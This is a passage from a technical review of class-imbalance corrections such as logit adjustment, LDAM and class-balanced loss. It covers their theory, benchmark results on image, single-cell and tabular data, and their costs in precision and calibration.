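Kini and colleagues' model has no constant b, and Lyu and colleagues' model leaves b unconstrained. Gradient descent falls between the two, because b is one more network weight whose size counts towards the total length. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) extends the maximum-margin result to training in which w and b have different learning rates. The ratio of those rates determines how much the size of b counts. Multiplicative factors can therefore change the direction of w to some extent in ordinary training.

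Changing the loss doesn't avoid the problem entirely. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies weights for retraining the last layer with squared error, which doesn't keep lengthening w. For two Gaussian classes, some weight makes the error rates equal, but only if there are at most two features for each rare training example. By that rule, a ResNet-18, which has 512 features, would need at least 256 rare images. With fewer, the rare class has the higher error rate at any weight.

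### Label-distribution-aware margins

Two years before Kini and colleagues, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019) asked how wide each class's margin should be in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*. They started from a bound on a class's test error that is proportional to 1/(γ_y·√n_y), where γ_y is the class's margin and n_y is its number of training examples. A rare class has a small n_y, so it needs a larger margin for the same guarantee.

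With two classes, sliding the boundary takes margin from one class and gives it to the other, so γ_1 + γ_2 is fixed. Minimising the sum

1/(γ_1·√n_1) + 1/(γ_2·√n_2)

under that condition makes γ_y²·√n_y equal for the two classes, so each margin must be proportional to n_y^{−1/4}. A class with 50 images should have a margin 3.2 times as wide as a class with 5,000. Cao and colleagues note that a tighter bound might give n_y^{−1/3} instead, which would make the ratio 4.6.

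The derivation of the label-distribution-aware margin loss (LDAM) shifts the decision boundary without rotating it, as in Lyu and colleagues' result. In a linear model with a free bias term, LDAM would therefore amount to choosing a threshold.

LDAM subtracts C/n_y^{1/4} from the true class's logit, where n_y is the number of training examples in that class and C is a hyperparameter, and then applies cross-entropy. Kini and colleagues' theorem implies that the effect of this additive term should fade with long training. In practice, LDAM also rescales every feature vector and every last-layer weight vector to length 1, which keeps the logits from growing without limit, so the subtracted term stays large enough to matter. Li and colleagues' proof that class-by-class averaging restores neural collapse also fixes these lengths at 1, which is why loss weights can change the minimum in that setting.

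### Deferred reweighting

Cao and colleagues also proposed deferred reweighting, which trains the network without loss weights at first and applies them only when the learning rate drops for the last time. On CIFAR, this was at epoch 160 of 200.

Cao et al. (2019) gave two reasons for applying loss weights only after the learning rate drops. Large weights make early training unstable, and they seem to damage the features. To test the features, they took networks from just before the drop and trained new linear classifiers on a large balanced dataset. Features from plain training worked better than features from reweighted or resampled training. The weighted stage after the drop mostly adjusts the decision boundary, and it is too short and its learning rate too low to change the network much.

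The table compares errors on balanced test sets. The CIFAR datasets have an imbalance ratio of 100, and "step" again means that half the classes are rare.

| Method | CIFAR-10, long-tailed | CIFAR-100, long-tailed | CIFAR-100, step | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 29.6% | 61.7% | 61.5% | 42.9% |
| Class-balanced focal loss throughout | 25.4% | 64.0% | 80.2% | 38.9% |
| LDAM | 26.7% | 60.4% | 60.4% | 35.4% |
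| LDAM, deferred reweighting | 23.0% | 58.0% | 54.6% | 32.0% |

On the step version of CIFAR-100, where 50 classes have five images each, using class-balanced focal loss from the start of training raised the error by 19 points. Weights can evidently do a lot of harm during training even when they have no effect on the end state. The baseline may not have been well tuned, since Cui and colleagues reached an error of 60.4% on long-tailed CIFAR-100 with a smaller β. Adding deferred reweighting to LDAM lowered the error on every dataset.

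Deferring the weights helps plain cross-entropy too, reducing its error on iNaturalist from 42.9% to 36.3%. Under this schedule, inverse-frequency weights worked as well as weights based on the effective number of samples. A short weighted stage at the end is a form of early stopping, because it lasts only a few dozen epochs and the weights' effect has little time to fade. Cao and colleagues say they can't fully explain why the schedule works.

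### Scaling the scores after training

In *Multiplicative Logit Adjustment Approximates Neural-Collapse-Aware Decision Boundary Adjustment*, Hasegawa and Sato (2025) give a newer argument for multiplicative correction, based on the spread of features instead of the limit of training. They assume that the network has reached neural collapse, so all training images of a class share a single feature vector. New images of the class scatter around that vector, and the bound on their scatter shrinks roughly like 1/√n_y as the number of training images n_y grows. The boundary between two classes should therefore leave more room for the rarer one.

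If the feature vectors have the same length, the best boundary divides the angle between the classes in proportion to 1/√n_y. For classes with 500 and 5 images in CIFAR-100-LT, it lies about 8° from the common class's weight vector and 82° from the rare class's. Multiplying each class's logit by n_y^{−1/2} after training puts the boundary close to this, at about 6° from the common class. This correction gives the rare class the larger factor, whereas the vector-scaling loss gives it the smaller one because its factors apply during training.

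Hasegawa and Sato avoid the arbitrariness of weight normalisation by fixing the last layer's weight vectors in the symmetric arrangement. These vectors sum to zero, so the logits always do too.

In their experiments, multiplicative adjustment was as accurate as the boundaries from their theory, and additive adjustment was less accurate on some datasets. The theory suggests a power of 0.5. The best power was between 0.7 and 0.8 on CIFAR-100-LT, where the networks fitted every training image, and 0.2 on ImageNet-LT, where training accuracy was 86.6%. The datasets differ in other ways, but a network that fits its training data less closely seems to need a weaker correction of this kind.

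### Why the corrections still help on benchmarks

The maximum-margin argument doesn't contradict the benchmark gains from logit adjustment and class-balanced loss, because it describes a limit that ordinary training doesn't reach.

Training time is part of the reason. The CIFAR experiments of Cao and colleagues and of Kini and colleagues lasted 200 or 300 epochs, and networks approach the limit only logarithmically. Zhao and Thrampoulidis point out that even linear models approach the maximum-margin boundary only very late. Within that time, loss weights can speed up learning on rare classes. In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's four-digit experiment, the weighted network distinguished all four digits by step 70, while the unweighted one needed 183 steps. In their simplified model, at an imbalance ratio of 100, rare classes take ten times as long to learn as common ones without weights, and about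 1.3 times as long with them.

Weight decay also helps loss weights and offsets keep some influence even if training continues, because it keeps the logits finite. Cao and colleagues used a substantial L2 penalty, and Kini and colleagues followed their training settings. Most of the networks also use batch normalisation, which had a similar effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments.

Some networks never separate their training data. Zhu and colleagues' ResNet-50, for example, misclassified most of the tail-class training images in ImageNet-LT. Such a network still has to trade errors on one class against errors on another, and loss weights affect that trade-off.

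Researchers have tested parts of this explanation but not the whole. The long training runs by Byrd and Lipton and by Vo are the most direct evidence that the effect of weights fades, but they use only two classes and at least several hundred images of the rarer one. Vo also could not restore the effect with L2 regularisation on imbalanced data. This result counts against the role of weight decay, and nobody has yet explained it.

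The closest test on a long-tailed benchmark is Kini and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10-LT. After 200 epochs, the network with both additive terms and multiplicative factors had a training accuracy of about 97%, compared with 93% for multiplicative factors alone, and was more accurate on test images. After 300 epochs, the difference on test images had almost disappeared, as the theorem predicts for additive terms. However, they list the additive strength as τ = −0.5, which in their formula is the reverse of ordinary logit adjustment, so the run provides little evidence about how quickly the ordinary correction loses its effect. A more decisive experiment would train on the same long-tailed dataset for thousands of epochs, with and without weight decay, and track how much each correction still changes recall on the tail classes.

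## How the benefit depends on the number of rare-class examples

Logit adjustment and class-balanced loss change how a network weighs classes against one another, but they don't give it new information about the rare ones. Their benefit should therefore depend on how much the network can learn from the rare examples it has. A theorem makes this precise for a simple classifier. The experiments mostly agree, although some are weaker evidence than they look.

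### Ratio, share and count

The imbalance ratio, a class's share of the data and its number of examples are easy to confuse, but any one of them can change while another stays the same. The table shows a dataset with 100 rare examples and one common class of 9,900, followed by three ways of changing it.

| Dataset | Imbalance ratio | Rare share | Rare count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 1% | 100 |
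| Ten times as much of everything | 99 | 1% | 1,000 |
| Common class cut to a tenth | 9.9 | 9.2% | 100 |
| Common class split into ten equal classes | 9.9 | 1% | 100 |

In logit adjustment, the offset between two classes is the log of the ratio of their sizes. Suppose there are 10,000 common examples and 100 rare ones. Collecting ten times as much data for both classes gives the network 1,000 rare examples to learn from, but the offset stays the same. Cutting the common class to 1,000 examples instead halves the offset, although the network learns nothing more about the rare class.

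Most benchmarks change the imbalance ratio and the number of rare-class examples together. Buda, Maki and Mazurowski examined this problem in a 2018 study of convolutional networks and concluded that having fewer training examples in total could not fully explain the harm from imbalance, and that how the examples were spread among the classes also mattered.

### Three regimes

Lyu and colleagues proved a result that separates the count from the ratio. It concerns the maximum-margin boundary between two classes whose features are fixed. The rare class's share shrinks towards zero, and the training set has far more examples than features. Two numbers then decide what rebalancing can do:

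- F is the number of features per rare example, d/n_r, where d is the number of features and n_r is the rare class's count.
- D is the distance between the centres of the two classes, in standard deviations of the noise in each feature.

In the table, r is again the margin ratio (the rare class's margin divided by the common class's), and ≪ means "negligible compared with" as the number of features grows.

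| Signal | Condition | Result with equal margins (r = 1) | Margin ratios that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | F ≪ D² | Both error rates go to 0 | 1 ≤ r ≪ D |
| Moderate | D² ≪ F ≪ D⁴ | The classifier misses nearly every rare point | F/D² ≪ r ≪ √F |
| Weak | F ≫ D⁴ | Balanced error of about 50% | None |

Rebalancing makes a decisive difference when the signal is moderate, but it is unnecessary when the signal is strong and useless when it is weak. The conditions for these regimes don't include the imbalance ratio or the rare class's share of the examples. The theorem and its supporting lemmas give F/D² as the lower limit for r in the moderate regime, though a caption in the paper gives a smaller limit, the square root of F/D².

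### Where the regimes come from

The proof compares the maximum-margin classifier with a simpler one that has nearly the same margin. The simpler classifier's weight vector w points from the mean of the common-class training points to the mean of the rare-class ones, and its boundary lies halfway between the two means.

1. Averaging the rare points removes most of their noise, but the average still misses the true centre of the class by about √F. The common points are so numerous that their average is almost exact.
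2. The miss is almost perpendicular to the line between the true centres. The two training averages are therefore √(D² + F) apart, and the boundary is half that distance from the common centre.
3. New rare points don't share the noise of the training points. Measured along w, their centre is only D²/√(D² + F) from the common centre.
4. If F is greater than D², the distance in step 3 is less than the distance to the boundary, so most new rare points fall on the common side.
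5. New points scatter along w with a standard deviation of 1. When F is large, the distance in step 3 is about D²/√F. If that is well above 1, a boundary closer to the common class separates the two classes. If it is far below 1, the classes overlap almost completely and no boundary helps.

The table applies these formulas to a case with 10,000 features, class centres 10 standard deviations apart and unlimited common examples. The last column gives the ratio of margins, measured from the two training averages, that puts the boundary in the best place.

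| Rare examples | F | Rare points missed, halfway boundary | Error in each class, best boundary | Best margin ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.2 |
| 200 | 50 | 2.1% | 0% | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 0.02% | 3 |
| 50 | 200 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 5 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100% | 6.6% | 21 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100% | 30.9% | 201 |

With 50 rare examples, the halfway boundary misses almost every new rare point, and moving it recovers almost all of them. With a single example, even the best boundary gets nearly a third of the points wrong. The changes are gradual here because the theorem's sharp regimes hold in the limit as the number of features grows.

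The best margin ratio rises as the rare examples become fewer, and it doesn't depend on the number of common ones. Logit adjustment's offset, by contrast, also grows with the number of common examples. In a separate analysis, where the number of examples stays in proportion to the number of features, Lyu and colleagues found that the best margin ratio grows roughly as one over the square root of the rare class's share of the examples. For a share of 1%, that suggests a ratio of about 10, compared with about 3 under LDAM's fourth-root rule.

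Lyu and colleagues found the same three regimes in simulations with 2,000 features. The regimes are harder to apply to a deep network because the theorem assumes fixed features with independent noise, whereas a network learns its features, which tend to be correlated. D also differs from class to class, and five images are too few to estimate it well.

### Six losses on single-cell data

Dong and Zhong measured how the gain from changing the loss varies with class size, using data from biology. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures which genes are active in individual cells, and the task is to label each cell's type. They started from three pretrained models (scGPT, scBERT and Geneformer) and fine-tuned each on three datasets:

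- The multiple sclerosis dataset has 18 cell types and an imbalance ratio of 603. All the test cells come from people who contributed no training cells.
- Zheng68K has 11 cell types, and the smallest has about 70 training cells.
- The pancreas dataset has 14 cell types and an imbalance ratio of 2,822. Three of the types have no test cells, so Dong and Zhong left them out of the scores.

They tried six losses with three random seeds each, for a total of 162 runs. Every loss kept its default settings, including β = 0.9999 for class-balanced loss. A class counted as rare if it had less than 5% of the training cells. From each run they kept the model version with the best macro-F1 on a held-out tenth of the training data and evaluated it once on the test set.

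The table gives macro-F1 and average recall on rare classes. The last column gives each loss's average rank among the six losses by macro-F1, taken over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Loss | Sclerosis: F1 | Rare recall | Zheng68K: F1 | Rare recall | Pancreas: F1 | Rare recall | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 65.6% | 59.6% | 71.1% | 61.0% | 79.4% | 71.0% | 4.6 |
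| Inverse-frequency weights | 72.1% | 68.7% | 70.4% | 63.4% | 81.6% | 77.2% | 2.8 |
| Class-balanced | 71.6% | 68.5% | 70.8% | 64.9% | 81.6% | 74.6% | 2.4 |
| Focal | 66.2% | 60.5% | 71.8% | 62.5% | 78.7% | 70.4% | 3.4 |
| LDAM | 69.3% | 64.4% | 71.7% | 62.5% | 81.9% | 76.7% | 2.6 |
| Logit-adjusted | 65.0% | 63.2% | 70.4% | 68.5% | 76.1% | 76.6% | 5.2 |

Class-balanced loss had the best mean rank, but its macro-F1 was within half a point of that of plain inverse-frequency weights on every dataset. The scores of a single loss varied by two to six points across models and seeds. The ranking is therefore better evidence for weighting in general than for weighting by the effective number of samples.

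Logit adjustment came last, behind ordinary cross-entropy, even though it found as many rare cells as class-balanced loss. Average rare-class recall over the three datasets was 69.4% for logit adjustment, 69.3% for class-balanced loss and 63.9% for cross-entropy. But class-balanced loss raised rare-class precision by 3.1 points over cross-entropy, while logit adjustment had the lowest rare-class precision of the six because it gave rare labels to more cells of other types.

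Logit adjustment's last place on macro-F1 partly reflects the choice of score, because macro-F1 penalises low precision, whereas balanced error, which logit adjustment is designed to minimise, does not. That may not be the full explanation, since logit adjustment also did slightly worse than cross-entropy on the area under the precision-recall curve (0.700 against 0.712), which doesn't depend on any one threshold. However, that gap is small compared with the variation between runs.

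### Does the gain depend on class size?

For each rare class, Dong and Zhong took the best F1 score among the six losses and subtracted the score under cross-entropy. Across 19 rare classes, this gain had a correlation of −0.77 with the logarithm of the class's training count, so smaller classes tended to gain more. They conclude that the count predicts the benefit of reweighting, while the class's share of the data and the imbalance ratio do not. Their datasets partly fit this conclusion. The pancreas data have the highest imbalance ratio, but the best loss raised macro-F1 there by about 3%, compared with 9.9% on sclerosis and 0.9% on Zheng68K.

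The correlation probably overstates the effect, because the best of six noisy scores would usually beat cross-entropy even if all the losses were equally good. If chance alone makes a class's F1 vary from loss to loss with a standard deviation of σ, the best of the six beats cross-entropy by about 1.27σ on average. That is a gain of about 10 points when σ is 8 points, and about 1 point when σ is 1. Scores for small classes vary more, so they would appear to gain more even if no loss helped them. A fairer test would use the gain from one fixed loss, or choose the best loss for each class with one set of seeds and measure its gain with another.

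Rare classes with more examples also have less room to improve. Dong and Zhong note that many of their rare classes already did well under cross-entropy, so no loss could have raised their scores by much.

They also left out four classes because no loss had raised their average F1 to 0.2. Excluding classes by their results removes the cases in which a small class gained little. With the four included, the correlation weakens to −0.53 but is still statistically significant. A straight line probably fits the data poorly, because the gain is small for the tiniest classes, larger for somewhat bigger ones and small again for classes that cross-entropy handles well. This is roughly the pattern expected from the three regimes.

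There is weaker evidence that the number of rare-class examples matters more than their share of the data. The two are proportional within a dataset, so only comparisons between datasets can separate their effects, and the evidence covers just three. These datasets also differ in other ways; for example, the sclerosis data uses new patients for testing. Dong and Zhong report no corresponding correlation for share.

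Some of the gains are too large and consistent to be noise. With cross-entropy, both scBERT and Geneformer had an F1 score of zero on microglia, a type of immune cell in the brain, for every seed. Class-balanced loss and inverse-frequency weights raised Geneformer's score to between 0.84 and 0.87. They raised scBERT's score to about 0.9 on two seeds, but it stayed below 0.4 on the third.

### Classes with three training cells

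Two of the four excluded classes come from the sclerosis data, and each has three training cells. One is the phagocyte, a cell that engulfs debris, and the other is a subtype of oligodendrocyte, the cell that insulates nerve fibres. Both had F1 scores near zero under almost every loss and model, although scGPT reached 0.33 on the oligodendrocyte subtype with its best loss. A nearest-neighbour classifier and a random forest, trained directly on the gene measurements, scored zero on both, so the pretrained models are not the cause of the low scores.

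All three models assigned more than 90% of the misclassified phagocytes to the same two cell types, one of them another kind of oligodendrocyte. Phagocytes contain RNA from the oligodendrocyte material they have swallowed, so their gene readings resemble those of oligodendrocytes. In the theorem's terms, F is very large and D is small.

Dong and Zhong argue that the losses left some usable signal unused. They trained a new linear classifier on the features that the fine-tuned networks produced for the test cells. Its F1 scores on the two classes, between 0.18 and 0.47, were higher than the best that the same network had achieved with any loss. However, they trained and tested this classifier on different parts of the test set, which has 34 cells of the oligodendrocyte subtype and 82 phagocytes, so it learned from about 27 and 66 cells rather than three. The result suggests that the features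 can partly separate these classes given more examples, but it doesn't show that a better loss could have separated them with only three.

A class can evidently be hard to learn even with about 70 training examples if it looks enough like its neighbours. One of the four excluded classes belongs to Zheng68K, where even the smallest class has about 70 training cells.

### The best strength on finite data

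With unlimited data, the theory supports an adjustment strength of τ = 1. To find the best τ on finite data, Zhu and colleagues trained networks with the logit-adjusted loss on ten long-tailed datasets. They tried values from 1.0 to 1.3 in steps of 0.1 and went higher when the trend warranted it. The table gives test recall on Places-LT.

| τ | Head | Medium | Tail | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
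| 1.1 | 35.46% | 28.86% | 20.39% | 29.58% |
| 1.2 | 35.46% | 29.69% | 23.83% | 30.62% |
| 1.3 | 34.85% | 29.90% | 24.65% | 30.65% |
| 1.4 | 33.05% | 29.58% | 26.06% | 30.14% |
| 1.5 | 31.99% | 29.33% | 27.75% | 29.98% |
| 1.6 | 31.17% | 29.68% | 29.35% | 30.15% |

Overall recall peaks at τ = 1.3, but the peak is very flat. The difference between 1.2 and 1.3 is about 11 of the 36,500 test images. Raising τ from 1.2 to 1.6 mostly moves errors from tail classes to head classes. Tail recall rises by 5.5 points and head recall falls by 4.3, while overall recall changes by less than a point.

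Zhu and colleagues chose τ = 1.3 because it gave the highest recall on the test images. They measured the result on the same images, which favours the tuned value over τ = 1. When they repeated the training five times, recall averaged 30.1% at τ = 1.3, about half a point below the peak in the table, and 29.4% at τ = 1. They also tried no values below 1, so they couldn't have found out whether a weaker correction works better.

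The next table compares results for τ = 1 and the selected τ on all ten datasets, averaged over five runs. The number after each CIFAR dataset's name is its imbalance ratio.

| Dataset | Smallest class | All classes, τ = 1 | All classes, selected τ | Tail, τ = 1 | Tail, selected τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT, 10 | 500 | 88.9% | 89.3% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10-LT, 50 | 100 | 82.6% | 83.9% | 78.2% | 83.0% |
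| CIFAR-10-LT, 100 | 50 | 79.0% | 81.4% | 71.4% | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-100-LT, 10 | 50 | 60.3% | 60.4% | 53.4% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-100-LT, 50 | 10 | 50.3% | 50.7% | 37.0% | 40.1% |
| CIFAR-100-LT, 100 | 5 | 45.6% | 46.0% | 28.7% | 29.7% |
| ImageNet-LT | 5 | 51.1% | 51.6% | 29.4% | 32.9% |
| Places-LT | 5 | 29.4% | 30.1% | 18.5% | 24.2% |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 2 | 69.4% | 70.2% | 69.6% | 70.1% |
| LVIS | 1 | 24.3% | 25.0% | 2.4% | 3.3% |

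Tuning τ helped most on CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 100, where it raised recall by ten points on the four tail classes, which have between 50 and 232 images each. On CIFAR-100-LT at the same ratio, where the smallest class has five images, tail recall rose by only one point, less than the variation between runs. This may be because a network trained on a few dozen images of a class has learned something about it but puts the boundary in the wrong place, while a network trained on five has learned less, so moving the boundary helps less. The comparison is only suggestive because the two datasets also differ in their number of classes.

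How well a classifier recognises a rare class depends on more than the number of training images. On ImageNet-LT, Places-LT and iNaturalist, every tail class has fewer than 20 training images, but plain cross-entropy correctly classified 8.8%, 3.5% and 60.0% of their test images respectively. Some tail species on iNaturalist may be easier to recognise, and the network also learned its features from more than 400,000 photographs of other plants and animals. Either would increase the distance between classes relative to the noise.

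It is unclear why a τ above 1 often does better. Like Bhat and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues found that networks trained with cross-entropy give tail classes less probability on average than their share of the data. The shortfall was 13% on ImageNet-LT and 72% on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100. Zhu and colleagues approximate this bias by a power of the class size, with τ as the exponent. This is a reason to treat τ as adjustable, but it doesn't predict that the best value is above 1.

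Lyu and colleagues' theorem suggests another possible reason. In the moderate regime, a rare class needs a larger correction when it has fewer examples, even if the class ratio stays the same. A correction based only on class frequencies would then be too weak for small classes, and raising τ would partly make up for that. Nobody has tested this explanation on the benchmarks.

### Choosing τ without the test set

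Choosing τ properly requires held-out examples of the rare classes, which are scarce. With 10 held-out examples of a class, measured recall moves in steps of 10 points. If the true recall is 30%, the measurement has a standard error of about 14 points, far larger than most of the gains from tuning τ.

If a dataset has many tail classes, recall can be averaged over them. Holding out one image from each of ImageNet-LT's 136 tail classes would estimate their average recall with a standard error of about 4 points, but it would also remove a fifth of the training images from a class that has only five.

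On Places-LT, a slightly wrong τ lowers average recall only a little, because average recall is nearly flat around its peak. The error matters more to someone with a target for tail recall, which changes quickly with τ.

### Tables of data

The most extensive comparison by dataset size is *Tabular Imbalanced Learning* (Liu and Luo, 2026). It tested more than 40 methods on 57 datasets, 34 of them with two classes. The datasets are tables of numbers and categories, such as medical or financial records. Most of the methods use XGBoost, a program that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The methods include class weights, modified losses, resampling and ensembles, but not deep networks or logit adjustment. Liu and Luo tuned each method's settings over 20 trials.

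The table shows the method with the best average macro-F1 in each size group, with the standard deviation over five random seeds.

| Total examples | Two classes | Macro-F1 | More than two classes | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | Boosting with class costs | 72.6% ± 8.7 | Synthetic rare examples | 88.6% ± 2.6 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Ensemble trained on undersampled data | 74.1% ± 3.6 | Class weights | 74.1% ± 1.6 |
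| Over 10,000 | XGBoost with an asymmetric loss | 75.7% ± 1.9 | Class weights | 69.7% ± 0.6 |

On two-class data, ensembles performed best on small datasets and modified losses on large ones. The ranking on the small datasets is hardly reliable, because the top five methods are within 2.5 points of each other and their scores vary by about nine points between seeds. Small validation sets are part of the reason. Liu and Luo held out a tenth of the training split, which is fewer than 80 examples for a dataset of under 1,000, and only a few of those would belong to the rare class.

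The datasets are grouped by total number of examples. A dataset with 5,000 rows may have 500 rare-class examples or 10, so the results don't show how the benefit depends on the number of rare-class examples.

On data with more than two classes, the corrections added little. Plain XGBoost scored 74.6%, XGBoost with class-balanced weights 74.7%, and the best method 75.8%. Average scores were lower than plain XGBoost's for the resampling methods (70.5%), the modified learners (71.2%) and the ensembles (63.6%), so a poor choice of method could lower the score by more than the best choice raised it. In CLIMB, another benchmark of tabular data from 2025, simple rebalancing also had limits, but the results favoured ensembles.

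The corrections mattered much more on two-class data, where plain XGBoost scored 60.9% and the best method 73.9%. Liu and Luo didn't include the simplest remedy, moving the plain model's threshold, so it is unclear how much of the 13-point gain needed a special training method.

### Comparing with a well-tuned baseline

The gain from a correction also depends on how well the baseline model is tuned. In 2023, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues reported that tuning ordinary parts of training, such as batch size, data augmentation and the optimiser, could match methods designed for imbalanced data.

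Other results fit this. On CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, Lu and colleagues' carefully regularised network with an ordinary last layer did better than Zhu and colleagues' network with the logit-adjusted loss. On ImageNet-LT, tuning τ raised overall recall by half a point, while adding ProCo to the loss with τ = 1 raised it by almost six points.

In the single-cell study, Dong and Zhong trained scBERT with plain cross-entropy on the sclerosis data and got a macro-F1 of 0.64, whereas an earlier study had reported 0.86 for the same model, dataset and loss. They attribute the gap to differences in the model's configuration, including the batch size and learning-rate schedule. The gap is more than three times the largest average gain from any of the six losses on that dataset. Dong and Zhong ran every loss with default settings, so their ranking of the losses might change with better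 settings.

A strong baseline narrows the gap in overall accuracy more than the gap between head and tail classes. Even with Lu and colleagues' well-tuned features, correcting the last layer more than doubled tail recall. The two steps therefore solve partly different problems, and a comparison that tunes only one will overstate its benefit.

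## What the corrections cost in precision and calibration

When rare classes stay rare in use, a corrected classifier raises more false alarms for those classes, and its probabilities no longer match the frequencies its users will see. Much of this doesn't show up in long-tailed benchmarks because their test sets are balanced. How much these problems matter depends on how people use the outputs.

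### The precision arithmetic

In the two-Gaussian example, 500 of 10,000 points are rare. The uncorrected classifier, with its boundary at 1.04, finds 323 of them and mislabels 67 common points as rare. Full correction (τ = 1) moves the boundary to 0, where the classifier finds 461 rare points and mislabels 747 common ones. Recall rises from about 65% to 92%, while precision falls by more than half:

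precision without correction = 323 / (323 + 67) = 82.8%

precision with full correction = 461 / (461 + 747) = 38.2%

With the correction, the classifier finds 138 more rare points and raises 680 more false alarms, about five for each extra rare point found. Balanced error counts a missed rare point as 19 mislabelled common ones, so the correction is well worth making by that measure. Moving the boundary any further would not reduce balanced error, because points at the new boundary are equally typical of both classes, and there are therefore 19 common points there for every rare one.

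The drop in precision therefore comes from the choice to minimise balanced error, not from a defect in logit adjustment. Any other method that reached the same minimum would have the same precision. If the classes were equally common, the same boundary would give a precision of 92%. The table shows what happens as the rare class gets rarer.

| Rare share | Recall, uncorrected | Precision, uncorrected | Recall, corrected | Precision, corrected |
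|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 10% | 74% | 85% | 92% | 57% |
| 5% | 65% | 83% | 92% | 38% |
| 1% | 42% | 78% | 92% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 15% | 73% | 92% | 1% |

Dong and Zhong measured this trade-off on cell data, where logit adjustment had the lowest rare-class precision of six losses. Low precision is also a problem for systems that rank cases well. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest to detect early cancer in images of the oesophagus, which scored 11 teams at a realistic ratio of 100 normal images to every image with a lesion. Several systems separated the two kinds of image well overall, but most had low precision. At that ratio, a system that finds 90% of lesions has a precision above 50% only if it flags fewer than 0.9% of the normal images.

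### What a corrected probability means

The outputs of a fully corrected network estimate the balanced posterior, the class probabilities that would hold if all classes were equally common, so they overstate the probability of the rare class in data where that class is still rare. In the Gaussian example, the correction multiplies the odds of the rare class by 19.

| True probability of "rare" | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
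|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected output | 16% | 50% | 83% | 95% |

Anyone who added up the corrected probabilities over the 10,000 points would expect about 1,500 rare points, three times the true number.

If the class mix in use is known, the outputs are easy to convert. Let q_y be the share of class y in use. Then

P_q(y | x) = q_y · P_bal(y | x) / Σ_{y′} q_{y′} · P_bal(y′ | x)

This is the same as adding log q_y to each corrected logit. The wildlife photograph had corrected probabilities of 9% for deer, 37% for fox and 54% for lynx. With the training mix of 90% deer, 8% foxes and 2% lynx, the formula gives the original probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. In a reserve with 60% deer, 30% foxes and 10% lynx, the same photograph would get 24% for deer, 51% for fox and 25% for lynx.

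Other corrections need slightly different conversions. For a network trained with the logit-adjusted loss at strength τ, the raw logits plus τ·log π_y estimate the ordinary log-posterior, and adding log(q_y/π_y) converts them to the new mix. With loss weights ω_y, the outputs describe a mix in which the share of class y is proportional to ω_y·π_y, so one multiplies each probability by q_y/(ω_y·π_y) and rescales the results to sum to one. For class-balanced loss, ω_y is one over the effective number of samples. The conversion for weighted losses assumes that the weights had their full effect, which they may not have in a network that fits its training data.

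### When the mix is unknown

A wrong guess about the class mix can greatly change what a corrected output means. A corrected output of 90% means a true probability of 32% if the rare class makes up 5% of examples, 50% if it makes up 10%, and 19% if it makes up 2.5%.

The simplest remedy is to label a random sample of cases from where the classifier will be used and estimate the class shares from it. For a class with a true share of 5%, a sample of 400 gives an estimate with a standard error of about one percentage point. If nobody can label new cases, the procedure of Saerens and colleagues estimates the shares from the unlabelled inputs, provided that P(x | y) hasn't changed since training.

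Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, also allow estimates of each class's share in use to come from medical records or epidemiological studies. They then recalibrate the network on held-out images from its development, weighting each class by its expected share in use divided by its share in those images. The recalibration fits a temperature, which divides all the logits, and one constant for each class.

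Godau and colleagues tested this with neural networks on 30 medical-image tasks, with imbalance ratios of up to 10 at deployment. Calibration error grew as the deployment class mix moved away from balance. Fitting only the temperature did not prevent the increase, because dividing all the logits by the same number can't favour one class over another. With the constants and the weights, the error stayed close to zero, even when the researchers deliberately made the assumed class shares slightly wrong.

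One can also leave the outputs unconverted and treat them as evidence. In a two-class problem, corrected odds of 9 to 1 for the rare class mean that the input is nine times as typical of that class as of the common one. This ratio does not depend on the class proportions, so each hospital could combine it with its own rate of disease.

### Evidence from clinical risk models

Medical statisticians have made a strong case against imbalance corrections. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) fitted logistic regression to training data balanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, which creates synthetic rare examples between existing ones.

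In their case study, models predicted whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, using data on 3,369 women, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. All the models ranked the women about equally well, with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random malignant case above a random benign one.

Balancing the classes made the models overstate risk. The calibration intercept is the constant that must be added to a model's log-odds to make its predictions right on average, so a negative value means that the predicted risks are too high. It was about 0.05 without balancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it. The training data had 2,177 benign cases and 518 malignant ones, so the change in class shares alone predicts an intercept of −log(2,177/518), or −1.44. In simulations where 1% of cases had the event, the intercepts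 were −4.5 or lower, compared with a predicted −4.6. The change in class shares therefore explains nearly all of the overstatement, and refitting the intercept removed it.

At a threshold of 50%, balancing raised recall for malignant tumours from 31% to between 69% and 75%. The uncorrected model reached the same range with its threshold lowered to 19%, the share of malignant cases in the training data.

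Later studies have mostly extended these findings to other models. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues) derives a formula that adjusts the outputs of models trained on artificially balanced data. The formula generally improved calibration and did not change discrimination (how well a model ranks cases).

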